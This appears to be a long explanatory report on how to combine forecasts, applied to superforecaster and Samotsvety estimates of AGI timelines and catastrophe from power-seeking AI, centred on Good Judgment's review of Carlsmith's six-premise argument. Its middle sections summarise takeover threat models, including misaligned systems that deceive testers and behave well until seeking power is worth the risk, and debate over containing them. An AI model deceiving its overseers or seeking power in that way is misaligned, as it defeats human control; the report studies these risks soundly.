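The best evidence on these steps comes from experiments inside the IARPA tournament. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers its first two years and 199 questions. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone, alone but able to see how other people's forecasts were distributed, or in a team. The training took about 45 minutes. Teams had up to 25 members in the first year and 15 in the second, and each member still made their own forecast.

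These are some of the average Brier scores for questions that stayed open at least a month, on the older scale, where a constant 50% forecast scores 0.5.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Year 1, team, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Year 1, team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
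| Year 2, team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Year 2, superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training alone lowered scores by 6% to 10% in the first year, a large effect for 45 minutes of work. This fits the 6% to 11% that Kokotajlo quotes for the whole tournament. The benefit of teamwork depended more on timing. Untrained teams scored only 5% lower than untrained individuals in the first week of a question, but 29% lower in the last. In the second year, the first-week gap was 17%.

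The first-week scores are a better guide to a one-off forecast about 2070 than the last-week scores. Superforecasters made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams, so their last-week score of 0.07 reflects a lot of updating. But they were also far ahead in the first week.

The table gives scores for individual forecasters, but a client buys their combined forecast. Combining forecasts cancels some individual errors, which leaves fewer for teamwork to correct. That may be why the 23% advantage that Tetlock reports for teams over individuals falls to about 10% when teams are compared with the wisdom of the crowd.

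### When discussion makes the panel worse

Discussion can spread good information, but it can also lead people to copy each other. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) predicts mixed benefits from all but the most skilfully run teams, because conformity can amplify bias and noise. Copying may look like an improvement because it can make individual forecasts more accurate. In Mellers and colleagues' experiment, people who worked alone but saw the distribution of others' forecasts were more accurate than those who did not see it. Someone with a poor forecast benefits from moving towards the crowd, but the crowd then loses an independent opinion.

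A little algebra shows the cost. Suppose each of *n* forecasters makes an error with variance *σ*², and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*. The error of their average has variance

*σ*²(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

With eight forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of their average forecast is 0.39*σ*². If discussion raises the correlation to 0.6, the variance becomes 0.65*σ*². Discussion would have to cut each person's own error variance by about 40% to keep the panel as accurate as before. Hiring more people doesn't solve this, since the variance can never fall below *ρσ*².

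Even good teams can agree on a low probability for an event that then happens. One question in 2011 asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters began near the base rate of 20% and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question and untrained individuals 1.31, equivalent to steady forecasts of about 15% and 19%. A 15% event should happen about one time in seven, so this result doesn't show that the teams were herding. The main reason to collect private forecasts first is that a client can't tell from the final number whether a consensus is justified or copied.

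### Four ways to combine forecasts

Let the panel's probabilities be *p*₁ to *p*ₙ.

- The mean is their sum divided by *n*.
- The median is the middle value, or halfway between the middle two if *n* is even.
- A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.
- The geometric mean of odds converts each probability to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the odds together, takes the *n*th root to get *G*, and converts back with *G*/(1 + *G*).

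Some papers call the last rule the average of log odds, because averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result.

All four rules treat disagreement as noise around a common answer. Satopää and colleagues point out that this can waste information when forecasters disagree because they know different things. They also note that the mean is often too close to 50%. Near zero, a forecast can be too high by much more than it can be too low, so random errors push the average up. The reverse happens near 100%.

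One argument for pooling forecasts with the geometric mean of odds is that, unlike the ordinary mean of probabilities, it gives the same result whether the panel pools before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose everyone agrees that some new evidence is three times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. Each forecaster should then triple their odds, which also triples the panel's pooled odds.

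The rule also has a decent record. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, found that the geometric mean of odds beat both the mean and the median on geopolitical questions, using forecasts from more than 1,300 people. On about 850 settled Metaculus questions, it did slightly better than both, with an unweighted score of 0.130 on a 0 to 1 scale where lower is better, compared with 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean.

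The case against the geometric mean of odds is that the pooled probabilities may not sum to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three experts and three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives each outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%, while the ordinary mean gives each a third.

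The gap can be much worse than 2.5 points for rare events. In one hypothetical case, AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or through a takeover, but not both. One forecaster gives 10% to misuse and 0.1% to takeover, and another gives the reverse. Both put the total at 10.1%, so pooling their totals also gives 10.1%. Pooling each route separately by the geometric mean of odds gives about 1% each, or 2% in all. A client who splits a catastrophe into routes and uses this rule could therefore get an estimate about four-fifths lower, even though no forecaster has changed their mind.

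### Weighting and extremizing

A client can also give better forecasters more weight. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Crowd prediction systems* on 136 questions from the tournament's last year. Their full formula used the more recent forecasts, gave extra weight to people with good records, and extremized the result. The most accurate superforecaster got about 13 times the weight of the median one. Among 430 ordinary forecasters in teams, the formula lowered the Brier score from 0.228 for a simple mean to 0.203, an 11% improvement. Among 139 superforecasters, the score fell from 0.166 to 0.156, a 6% improvement.

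The choice of forecasters mattered more than the formula. A simple mean of the superforecasters' forecasts scored 18% lower (better) than the full formula applied to the ordinary forecasters, based on these rounded scores (the paper gives 15%). A small panel did nearly as well as the full one. With only two of the ten superforecaster teams, or 24 to 28 people, the simple mean had an average score of 0.176, 6% worse than with all ten.

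When two methods are close in accuracy, weighting can still determine which does better. An earlier comparison, *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that a prediction market was more accurate than the simple mean of people's stated probabilities. Teams' forecasts beat the market only after the researchers weighted them by recency and past accuracy and recalibrated the result.

Long-range AI questions have no settled results yet, so a client can't use them to learn the weights. A client can use geopolitical records instead, but that assumes the people who forecast geopolitics better will also forecast AI better. I would be even more wary of extremizing. Atanasov and colleagues raised the pooled odds to a power of 1.32 for superforecasters and 1.5 for ordinary teams, using values learned from earlier seasons. The usual justification is that each forecaster holds a different piece of the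 evidence, so the group should be more confident than its average member. That is less convincing for a panel whose members have read the same report and discussed it for weeks. One expert told Kokotajlo that more recent data made extremizing's success in the tournament look like a fluke.

### Eight forecasts of AGI by 2030

In January 2023, Samotsvety's eight forecasters gave probabilities of 39%, 28%, 26%, 35%, 40%, 33%, 20% and 23% for AGI by 2030. The mean and median are both 30.5%. Dropping the highest and lowest forecasts gives a trimmed mean of 30.7%.

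For the geometric mean of odds, 39% becomes 0.39/0.61 = 0.64, 28% becomes 0.39, and so on down to 0.25 for 20%. The eighth root of the product of these odds is 0.429, which converts back to a probability of 0.429/1.429, or 30.0%.

The four rules agree to within a percentage point because the forecasters do not differ much. The highest odds are less than three times the lowest, and over such a narrow range log odds rise almost linearly with probability. A client can use any of the four. Extremizing would change the forecast far more. Raising the odds to the power of 1.32 would lower the mean from 30.5% to 25%, and a power of 1.5 would lower it to 23%.

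### Eighteen forecasts of an existential catastrophe

In the first round of Good Judgment's review, 21 superforecasters estimated the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Three didn't give a single number, answering "Less than 1%", "Well below .5%" and "20% or around 0%". The other 18 answers were 0%, 0.000002%, 0.000009%, 0.04%, 0.1% three times, 0.2% twice, 0.3%, 0.4%, 0.5%, 0.8%, 5% twice, 7.7%, 12% and 15%.

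| Rule | AGI by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 30.5% | 2.6% |
| Mean without the highest and lowest answer | 30.7% | 2.0% |
| Median | 30.5% | 0.25% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 30.0% | 0% |
| Geometric mean of odds, leaving out the 0% | not needed | 0.17% |

The ninth and tenth answers are 0.2% and 0.3%, so the median is 0.25%, which Good Judgment rounds to 0.3%. The mean is more than ten times as high. The five answers of 5% or more account for 94% of it.

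The geometric mean of odds is zero because a single forecast with odds of zero makes the whole product zero. One forecaster can therefore overrule the other seventeen, even if they all say 99%. The reviewer who gave 0% may not have meant that catastrophe is impossible. The same reviewer gave 0.0% for one of the six steps in the argument, which could be a very small number rounded to zero.

Leaving that answer out gives a pooled forecast of 0.17%, but discards the most sceptical opinion on the panel. Replacing it with a small number requires someone to choose the number. One in a million gives 0.11%, and one in a billion gives 0.08%. In a 2022 study, Satopää and colleagues replaced every 0% with 1%, which is reasonable for the geopolitical questions they studied. It would be unreasonable here, because the reviewer who said 0% would count as more worried than twelve of the others, and the pooled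 forecast would rise to 0.19%.

The rule for combining forecasts matters much more here because the highest odds are almost nine million times the lowest, even with the 0% left out. Nearly all of that variation falls within the first percentage point on the probability scale, but it is spread out on the log-odds scale. Changing two answers shows the effect (with the 0% left out of the geometric mean).

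- If the forecaster at 0.000002% had said 0.1%, the mean would rise by less than 0.01 points, but the geometric mean of odds would almost double, from 0.17% to 0.32%.
- If the forecaster at 15% had said 30%, the mean would rise from 2.6% to 3.5%, but the geometric mean of odds would rise by only about 0.01 points.

The mean depends mainly on the highest forecasts, and the geometric mean of odds depends heavily on how close to zero the lowest ones are. The median depends on neither. It also works well with vague answers, because calculating it only requires knowing which side of the middle they fall on. Any plausible reading of the three non-numerical answers leaves the median between about 0.2% and 0.4%.

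The tournament results can't settle which rule is best in this range. A rule can score best in a tournament of forecasts around 30% and still be badly wrong about rare catastrophes. If one rule gives 0.25%, another gives 2.6%, and the event doesn't happen, their Brier scores differ by about 0.0007 on the 0 to 1 scale, which is too small to detect among the differences on ordinary questions.

The choice between the mean and the median depends partly on why the forecasters disagree. If the client thinks that one of the 18 has the right view of AI but has no idea which one, the chance of catastrophe is the mean, 2.6%, however many of the others are near zero. If the client thinks they are all making noisy estimates from the same evidence, the median is more sensible, because a few wild answers shouldn't determine the result. The 0.000002% forecast looks noisy in this way, since it is the product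 of six estimated probabilities and an error in any of them affects the answer. I don't think either view is obviously right. A funder deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe should at least see the mean next to the median, because the forecasters who gave 12% and 15% may have noticed something that the rest missed.

### What to ask for

A client should ask for every individual forecast from before and after the discussion, with enough decimal places to tell 0% from one in a million. Each forecaster can have an anonymous label that stays the same across questions. The client can then try other ways of combining the forecasts and check whether a forecaster's answers to the separate steps fit their overall answer.

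The panel and the client should agree on the rule for combining forecasts before any come in. Otherwise, people can choose a rule afterward to make the result look alarming or reassuring. Good Judgment's first round, for example, can be reported as 2.6% or 0.17%, depending on the rule. The agreement should cover how to handle answers of 0% and answers that aren't numbers, and whether anyone will trim, weight or extremize the forecasts.

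The range should come from the forecasters' actual answers. The middle half of Good Judgment's 18 numerical answers run from 0.1% to 5%, and a client learns much more from that range than from the median alone. Samotsvety publishes a "95% CI" of 16% to 45% for AGI by 2030, but this is the mean of the eight answers plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. It shows how much the forecasters differ, and doesn't have a 95% chance of containing the truth. The same formula, applied to the year by which forecasters are 90% sure of AGI, gives a range that starts in 2008, fifteen years before they made the forecast.

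Finally, the client should get written reasons from every forecaster, in confidence if necessary. Of Good Judgment's 21 reviewers, 17 let the company publish their reviews. The four who declined include the forecaster who gave 0.000002% and the one who gave 7.7%, so the public can't see why two people who read the same report gave probabilities that differ by a factor of almost four million.

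## Good Judgment's review of the power-seeking AI argument

Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment $231,000 to have superforecasters review a report on power-seeking AI by its own analyst, Joe Carlsmith. The fee covered 21 written reviews and forecasts on eleven questions. The panel's final median probability for the catastrophe he describes was 1%, compared with 5% in his report.

According to Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the FTX Future Fund started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over after FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith, so it had a conflict of interest in commissioning a review of his work, though the result went against him. After discussing it with Good Judgment, Carlsmith made two changes to the public spreadsheet of answers, both of which he disclosed. He averaged one forecaster's two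 sets of answers, and he replaced another's answers of 0.01% with phrases he thought fitted the written review better, such as "Well below .5%". The second change barely affects the overall result, since restoring the 0.01% answers would lower the first-round median from 0.25% to 0.2%.

Of the 21 superforecasters who worked alone in the first round, ten called themselves AI experts and eleven did not. Others added their forecasts before the final updates in May 2023. Carlsmith reports in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the superforecasters filled in nearly the same survey as the specialists and academics who had reviewed the argument earlier, so a client can compare the two groups step by step.

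The earlier survey asked for rough probabilities and suggested thinking of them as choices between bets. Someone who thinks an event is less than 10% likely would rather bet on one face of a ten-sided die than on the event for a chance at $10,000. This method is harder to apply to the panel's lowest answers. A forecaster who says 0.000002% should value a bet on the catastrophe the same as one ticket in a lottery of 50 million tickets for the same prize.

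### The six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the argument into six premises. Each premise is about what happens by 2070 and is conditional on the earlier ones being true.

1. **Timelines:** it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems, which beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), make plans, and understand what gaining power over people would do for them.
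2. **Incentives:** there are strong incentives to build them.
3. **Alignment difficulty:** it is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to use.
4. **High-impact failures:** some of the systems in use do seek power in such ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. **Disempowerment:** the power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
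6. **Catastrophe:** this loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Panel median, September 2022 | Panel median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
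| The six multiplied together | 5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Direct answer to the overall question | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

Carlsmith calls his numbers unstable. When he used low-end and high-end guesses for the premises, his overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. By May 2022, before the panel began, he had raised it to more than 10%, so the panel's final estimate was less than a tenth of his.

### Where the panel and Carlsmith part ways

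By May 2023 the panel gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and lower ones to the last three. Multiplying the probabilities one premise at a time shows the combined effect of these differences.

| Chance that every premise is true up to and including | Carlsmith | Panel, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 52% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty | 21% | 42% |
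| High-impact failures | 14% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Halfway through the argument, the panel is twice as worried as Carlsmith because it is more confident that APS systems will be feasible and that aligning them will be hard. Carlsmith puts only 40% on alignment being hard because developers need a system to behave well only in the situations it meets, not in every imaginable one. He thinks training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary tests would expose many problems unless the system was deceiving its testers.

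Carlsmith and the panel give similar chances of a trillion dollars of damage, 14% and 10% respectively. Almost all of the gap between their final estimates comes from what they expect to happen afterwards. Given that much damage, Carlsmith's last two answers imply a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe, and the panel's imply 2%.

Dividing Carlsmith's probability for each premise by the panel's gives ratios of 0.81, 0.89, 0.69, 2.6, 8 and 2.4, which multiply to about 25. The largest ratio, 8, is for disempowerment. If the panel had given that premise Carlsmith's 40% and changed nothing else, its product would have been 1.7%. If Carlsmith had given it the panel's 5%, his product would have been 0.6%.

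The fourth row of the table matters more than the last for some clients. A 10% chance of at least $1 trillion in damage is an expected loss of at least $100 billion. A finance ministry or an insurer would want to know about that even if it dismissed the final two premises.

### The argument over disempowerment

A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the world has recovered from worse. Carlsmith agrees that disempowerment is far from certain after damage on that scale. He expects serious failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, and he notes that countries have held back from human cloning and cut back on nuclear power after accidents. But he thinks these corrections could fail. AI capabilities might grow too fast for anyone to learn from the early failures. Safe methods might make systems less capable, so that careful developers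 fall behind reckless ones. Misaligned systems might behave well for years, until seeking power is worth the risk of being caught.

In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021), one of the earlier reviewers, argues for a lower figure. He gave disempowerment a probability of 20% and the whole argument 0.5%. He sees society as a collection of badly behaved agents that keep each other in check. China, for example, has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, and is probably seeking power, yet its rivals contain it. He expects a misaligned AI to be contained too, because it would appear in a world already full of other capable AIs.

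Carlsmith replies that no single system has to win. No one human rules the world, and humans compete constantly, but chimpanzees have still lost out to humans as a group. He imagines several powerful AIs, each trying to maximize clicks on a different website. They could hold each other in check indefinitely while people lost all influence over the outcome.

Aschenbrenner thinks that people could set one AI to fight another, and that American and Chinese military AIs would end up on the same side only after an extreme failure. Carlsmith answers that the AIs don't need to cooperate. If nobody has worked out how to align APS systems, every APS system that anyone builds will be misaligned. Anyone who wants their misaligned system to win a fight also has a reason to give it more resources and autonomy.

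Aschenbrenner's most concrete suggestion is to control computing power. If a system starts wreaking havoc, the US Navy can stop chip shipments, and missiles can destroy the system's data centres. Carlsmith accepts that dependence on large data centres would make a system easier to control. But training takes far more computing power than running a finished system, so a dangerous system might not need much of the world's supply. It could also buy or steal more, or persuade people to provide it, and governments might not agree in time that they should intervene.

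Some of Aschenbrenner's arguments are weaker against the fifth premise because of what it assumes. For example, he doubts that a deceptive system could seem harmless through all its training and testing, which is a good reason to lower the probability of the third or fourth premise. To estimate the fifth, though, a forecaster has to assume that alignment is hard, that people have used misaligned systems anyway, and that the damage has passed a trillion dollars. The Navy could still act in that world, but the tests have already failed. A forecaster who lowers all three probabilities because of the same argument counts it three times.

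The 2070 deadline may also explain part of the panel's 5%. If the damage passes a trillion dollars in 2065, the systems would have five years left to disempower everyone by the deadline. Carlsmith's estimate had the same deadline, but a forecaster who expects the damage to come late has more reason to give a low probability.

### What counts as losing power, and whether it is a catastrophe

The panel's median probability for the sixth premise, that it would be an existential catastrophe if AI permanently took power from nearly everyone, fell from 76.5% to 40%. Taken literally, this means the typical panellist came to think it probably would not be one. Carlsmith regards the premise as largely a matter of ethics, on which he is less inclined to defer to forecasters.

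Serious arguments support a lower number than Carlsmith's 95%. Aschenbrenner gave 50%, because AIs that escaped correction might have values that were only slightly wrong, or even better than human ones. Christian Tarsney, another reviewer, thought it plausible that humans in such cases should have handed over power but hadn't. Carlsmith accepts that sharing power with AIs may eventually be right, but wants people to choose it knowingly. He also doubts that intelligence leads to good values, since an AI built to lose at chess doesn't start trying to win as it becomes smarter.

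The scope of the fifth premise is also unclear. In his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Ben Garfinkel says he finds it hard to give the central claim a probability because he can't picture which outcomes count. Human extinction clearly does, as does an AI government that imprisons people. He asks about *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson's book about a future economy run by computer emulations of human minds. Carlsmith replies that it depends on whether the emulations are human and how deliberately people let them take over. He agrees that it would be "kind of an edge case" if a series of voluntary trades left the emulations in charge, even though most people wouldn't have wanted this on reflection.

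Two forecasters who agree completely about the future can still give different answers to the fifth and sixth premises, depending on what they count as disempowerment. One who includes mild outcomes should give a higher answer to the fifth premise and a lower one to the sixth than one who counts only terrible outcomes. A client who cares about people losing control, whether or not that counts as a catastrophe, can stop at the fifth premise. The product of the panel's medians for the first five premises is 0.5%.

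### Why the medians don't multiply

The panel's final answers look inconsistent. The six medians multiply to 0.2%, but the median direct answer was 1%. The panel also seems to think the catastrophe is twice as likely as the disempowerment that is supposed to cause it. In the first round, the product was higher than the direct answer, at 0.9% compared with 0.3%.

Medians don't have to multiply, even when every forecaster is perfectly consistent. Here are three invented forecasters and an argument with two steps.

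| Forecaster | Step 1 | Step 2, given step 1 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| B | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 16% |

Multiplying the medians for the two steps gives 4%, but the median for both steps together is 16%. If C gave 90% to each step instead, the median for each step would rise to 80% and their product to 64%, but the median for both together would still be 16%. The product of the medians can therefore be far too high or far too low.

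A better test is to multiply each forecaster's own answers, which the first-round spreadsheet makes possible. Twenty of the 21 forecasters gave a number for every premise, and the median of their products is 0.14%. Multiplying the median answers instead gives 0.9%, which is more than six times as high and so a poor summary of what the panel believed.

Of the 18 who gave a single number for the overall question, 13 were within 25% of their own product. The other five all gave a direct answer that was higher:

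- One answered 15%, but the steps multiply to 0.4%.
- One answered 5%, but the steps multiply to 0.007%. This is the reviewer whose last three answers look like estimates made without the required assumptions.
- One answered 5%, with a product of 2.8%.
- One answered 0.1%, with a product of 0.05%.
- One answered 0.1%, with a product of 0.005%. This forecaster's two sets of answers appear only as averages, which could explain some of the difference.

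The forecaster whose overall estimate was 15% gave 95%, 40%, 15% and 10% for the last four premises. These numbers may fall because each one estimates the chance that the argument holds up to that point, in which case they shouldn't be multiplied. This forecaster and the one whose product was 0.007% account for over 40% of the panel's mean of 2.6%, though neither one's answers to the premises match their overall estimate.

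The spreadsheet gives only medians for May 2023, so readers cannot use it to repeat the check for the final round. Between the rounds, the product of the medians fell by a factor of about four, while the direct answer rose by a similar factor.

### The multiple stage fallacy

Good Judgment's survey added one question to the earlier version. It asked forecasters whether multiplying their probabilities for the premises gave a different result from estimating the probability of the catastrophe directly, and if so, whether it was higher or lower. The question addressed the "multiple stage fallacy", the worry that splitting an event into many steps produces a probability that is too low.

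Carlsmith describes two ways this can happen. People may fail to imagine what they would believe if the earlier premises had come true, and so treat related premises as independent. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the total. Someone who never goes above 90% on a premise can give a six-premise argument at most about 53%, however good it is, but could give a three-premise argument about 73%.

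The effect reverses if the argument instead lists what must go right to avoid catastrophe. If six things must go right and this cautious forecaster gives each a 90% chance, the chance of catastrophe is 47%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Eli Lifland of Samotsvety, who reviewed the report, objected to its framing for similar reasons. Soares instead used three steps, with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%.

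A six-step estimate can also be too low because it leaves out other routes to the same outcome. For example, a company might release a power-seeking system by accident, even if using it never looked attractive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all the premises. He also defends breaking the argument into steps, because some events do require many things to happen, and a direct estimate can hide how many.

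The panel's first-round answers are weak evidence of the fallacy. All five large mismatches are in the direction the fallacy would produce. The 13 close matches are only weak evidence against it, because those forecasters may have got their overall answer by multiplying the probabilities they gave the premises. To test for the effect properly, a client would have to ask half the panel for the overall probability before showing them the premises.

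### Reconciling 1% with 6%

The panel also answered four supplementary questions. Its final median probabilities of AGI, on the $25-an-hour definition, were 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming AGI by 2070, it gave a 6% chance of catastrophe from loss of control by 2200.

The 40% for AGI by 2070 is half the 80% the panel gave APS systems by the same date. An APS system only has to beat people at some important tasks, while AGI must be able to do every job. Carlsmith accepts that the two answers are compatible but isn't sure the definitions justify such a large gap.

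The 6% forecast assumes AGI, unlike the 1% forecast. If the whole 1% came from futures with AGI by 2070, the chance of catastrophe in those futures would be 2.5% (0.01 ÷ 0.40). The other 3.5 percentage points would have to come from catastrophes after 2070 or ones that don't fit the six premises. This seems reasonable, because the 6% question covers another 130 years.

The 6% is harder to reconcile with the 0.2% from multiplying the premises. The same calculation converts 0.2% to a 0.5% chance in futures with AGI, so more than 90% of the risk would have to come later or by another route. A client who wants one figure from this commission for the risk by 2070 should therefore use the direct answer of 1%.

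### AI experts on the panel

In the first round, the forecasters who called themselves AI experts reached overall answers similar to everyone else's, but by a different route.

| First-round median | Ten self-described AI experts | Eleven others |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 75% | 60% |
| Incentives | 89.5% | 82% |
| Alignment difficulty | 65% | 40% |
| High-impact failures | 13.5% | 40% |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 10% |
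| Catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| Direct overall answer | 0.15% | 0.35% (the eight who gave a number) |

The experts thought alignment would be harder but a trillion dollars of damage much less likely. They also gave the most extreme forecasts, including all three below one in ten million and three of the five at 5% or more.

The AI experts and the other forecasters differed most on the sixth premise, where AI expertise should matter least. Six of the ten experts gave it 20% or less, compared with two of the eleven others. Two of those six had the largest mismatches and may not have made the required assumptions, so the experts' median of 20% could partly reflect how they read the question. With only ten or eleven people in each group, the medians can't show how AI expertise affects forecasts in general, but they do show that expertise alone doesn't explain why the panel's overall answer was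 so much lower than Carlsmith's.

### The specialists and academics who reviewed the report

Twelve of the earlier reviewers let Open Philanthropy publish their answers, and an academic economist declined. The twelve included philosophers, AI safety researchers and an academic computer scientist. Their overall probabilities ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares). The median was about 2.8%, roughly ten times the superforecasters' first-round median.

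The reviewers' median for alignment difficulty was 57.5%, almost the same as the panel's final figure. Like Carlsmith, they differed from the panel on later steps of the argument, with medians of 65% for high-impact failures and 50% for disempowerment, compared with the panel's 25% and 5%.

These reviewers weren't a random sample, and several already worked on AI risk. Carlsmith says the people he talks to most about the subject are heavily selected for being worried about it, and that this probably affects his own judgment. The comparison can't show that specialists in general are ten times as worried as superforecasters, but it suggests that both groups would learn most from arguing about whether people could regain control after a serious failure.

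The overall figures also hide disagreements about the individual premises. David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, and an anonymous software engineer both gave 2% overall. Wallace gave APS systems by 2070 a 10% chance, high-impact failures 95% and disempowerment 75%. The engineer gave APS systems 90%, high-impact failures 10% and disempowerment 90%. If APS systems became feasible tomorrow, Wallace's answers to the later premises would imply a chance of catastrophe of about 17%, while the engineer's would imply about 2.5%.

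Experienced forecasters can also give high estimates. Lifland, one of Samotsvety's founders, gave 30%, twice the highest individual estimate from Good Judgment's first-round panel. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe involving AI in any way at 35% to 40%.

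## Samotsvety's AI forecasts and the effect of who is on the panel

Lifland's teammates at Samotsvety, who had also read Carlsmith's report, put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 38%, assuming AGI by 2070. Good Judgment's panel gave 6% on a similar question. The forecasters on both panels had strong records, so a client needs to know how much of the gap comes from the questions and how much from the people.

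### The forecasts of September 2022

The forecasts began with a book review in which Lifland wrote that he had expected "tons of skepticism" when the group discussed Carlsmith's report, but almost everyone gave at least a 5% chance to disempowerment by 2070. A reader asked for the numbers, and the FTX Foundation separately asked for three forecasts. Lifland surveyed the group on all five questions at once.

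| Question | Combined forecast | Range of the 11 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 25% | 3% to 91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 81% | 45% to 99.5% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 10% to 70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 45% to 80% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, given AGI by 2070 | 38% | 4% to 98% |

Lifland dropped the highest and lowest answers to each question and took the geometric mean of the odds for the other nine. Samotsvety published no reasons with the numbers because the forecasters didn't have time to write them, so the FTX Foundation could see that one person said 4% and another 98%, but not why they disagreed.

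### The update of January 2023

When eight forecasters met on 21 January 2023 to update their timelines for Epoch, their average forecasts were 31% for AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Each also named the year by which they gave AGI a 50% chance. The average was 2041, raised by two late answers of 2050 and 2060. The other six named years between 2034 and 2039, and the median was 2038.

Samotsvety described its 2022 forecasts as "a bit lower" than the new ones, but the difference was large for the early 2040s. A straight line between the new figures for 2030 and 2050 gives about 50% by the end of 2042. Four months before the new forecasts, the group had given 32% for almost the same date, under the FTX definition.

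The group cited its members' own experience with new AI systems, the applications other people were building on them, and Microsoft's talks about investing billions more in OpenAI. Its members also relied less than before on base rates and more on thinking through how AI might progress year by year, including the chances of a slowdown or a war over Taiwan. Epoch AI considers this change of method a large factor.

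A change of method can raise a forecast without any new evidence. For example, a forecaster who gave equal weight to a base rate of 11% for AGI by 2030 and a more direct estimate of 40% would get 25.5%. Cutting the weight on the base rate to a quarter would raise the forecast to about 33%, with both estimates unchanged. A client who receives an updated forecast should ask how much of the change comes from new evidence and how much from reweighting.

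### Forecasts since then

*Samotsvety probabilities for potential precursors of existential risk* (October 2024) gave a 10% chance that AI would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years, compared with 23% for war and 22% for a natural pandemic. The forecasts were for Sentinel, a project that watches for emerging global catastrophes. Four of the seven forecasters had also taken part in the September 2022 forecasts.

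Six of them answered the AI question, with 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The 10% is the geometric mean of their odds, and the ordinary mean is 17%. One forecaster's comment shows where the 40% came from:

- a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, and a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrives, which contributes 28 points
- a 60% chance of no superintelligence, and a 20% chance of a million deaths anyway, which contributes 12 points.

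This forecaster counted wars fought with AI as well as misuse and takeover. Another was unsure whether AI-caused wars belonged in the category, so the six may not have been forecasting the same thing. A third reported swinging between 0.2% and 20% and joked about averaging the two. The geometric mean of those figures is 2%, which is one of the six answers. That forecaster's mood could affect the estimate more than any change a client made to the question's wording.

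Sentinel drew its foresight team from Samotsvety's top forecasters and focuses on time scales that suit human judgment. In the summer of 2026, its forecasters gave a 60% chance that by the end of the year the US would have binding legislation or an executive order explicitly addressing AI risks. Individual forecasts ran from 53% to 70%, a far narrower range than on any of the five 2022 questions.

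Lifland has continued to forecast AI separately from Samotsvety. He contributed to AI 2027, which gave roughly a 25% chance that AI systems would become superhuman coders in 2027, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. FutureSearch reports that he and Daniel Kokotajlo moved their AGI dates later during 2025, then earlier in early 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures forecasting work Lifland is part of, moved the dates slightly earlier again. These are the views of a few specialists, not an updated forecast from Samotsvety.

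### How much the wording explains

Three of Samotsvety's 2022 questions have close matches in Good Judgment's final round.

| Question | Samotsvety, September 2022 | Good Judgment, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by about 2043 | 32% | 12% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 60% |
| Catastrophe, given AGI by 2070 | 38% | 6% |

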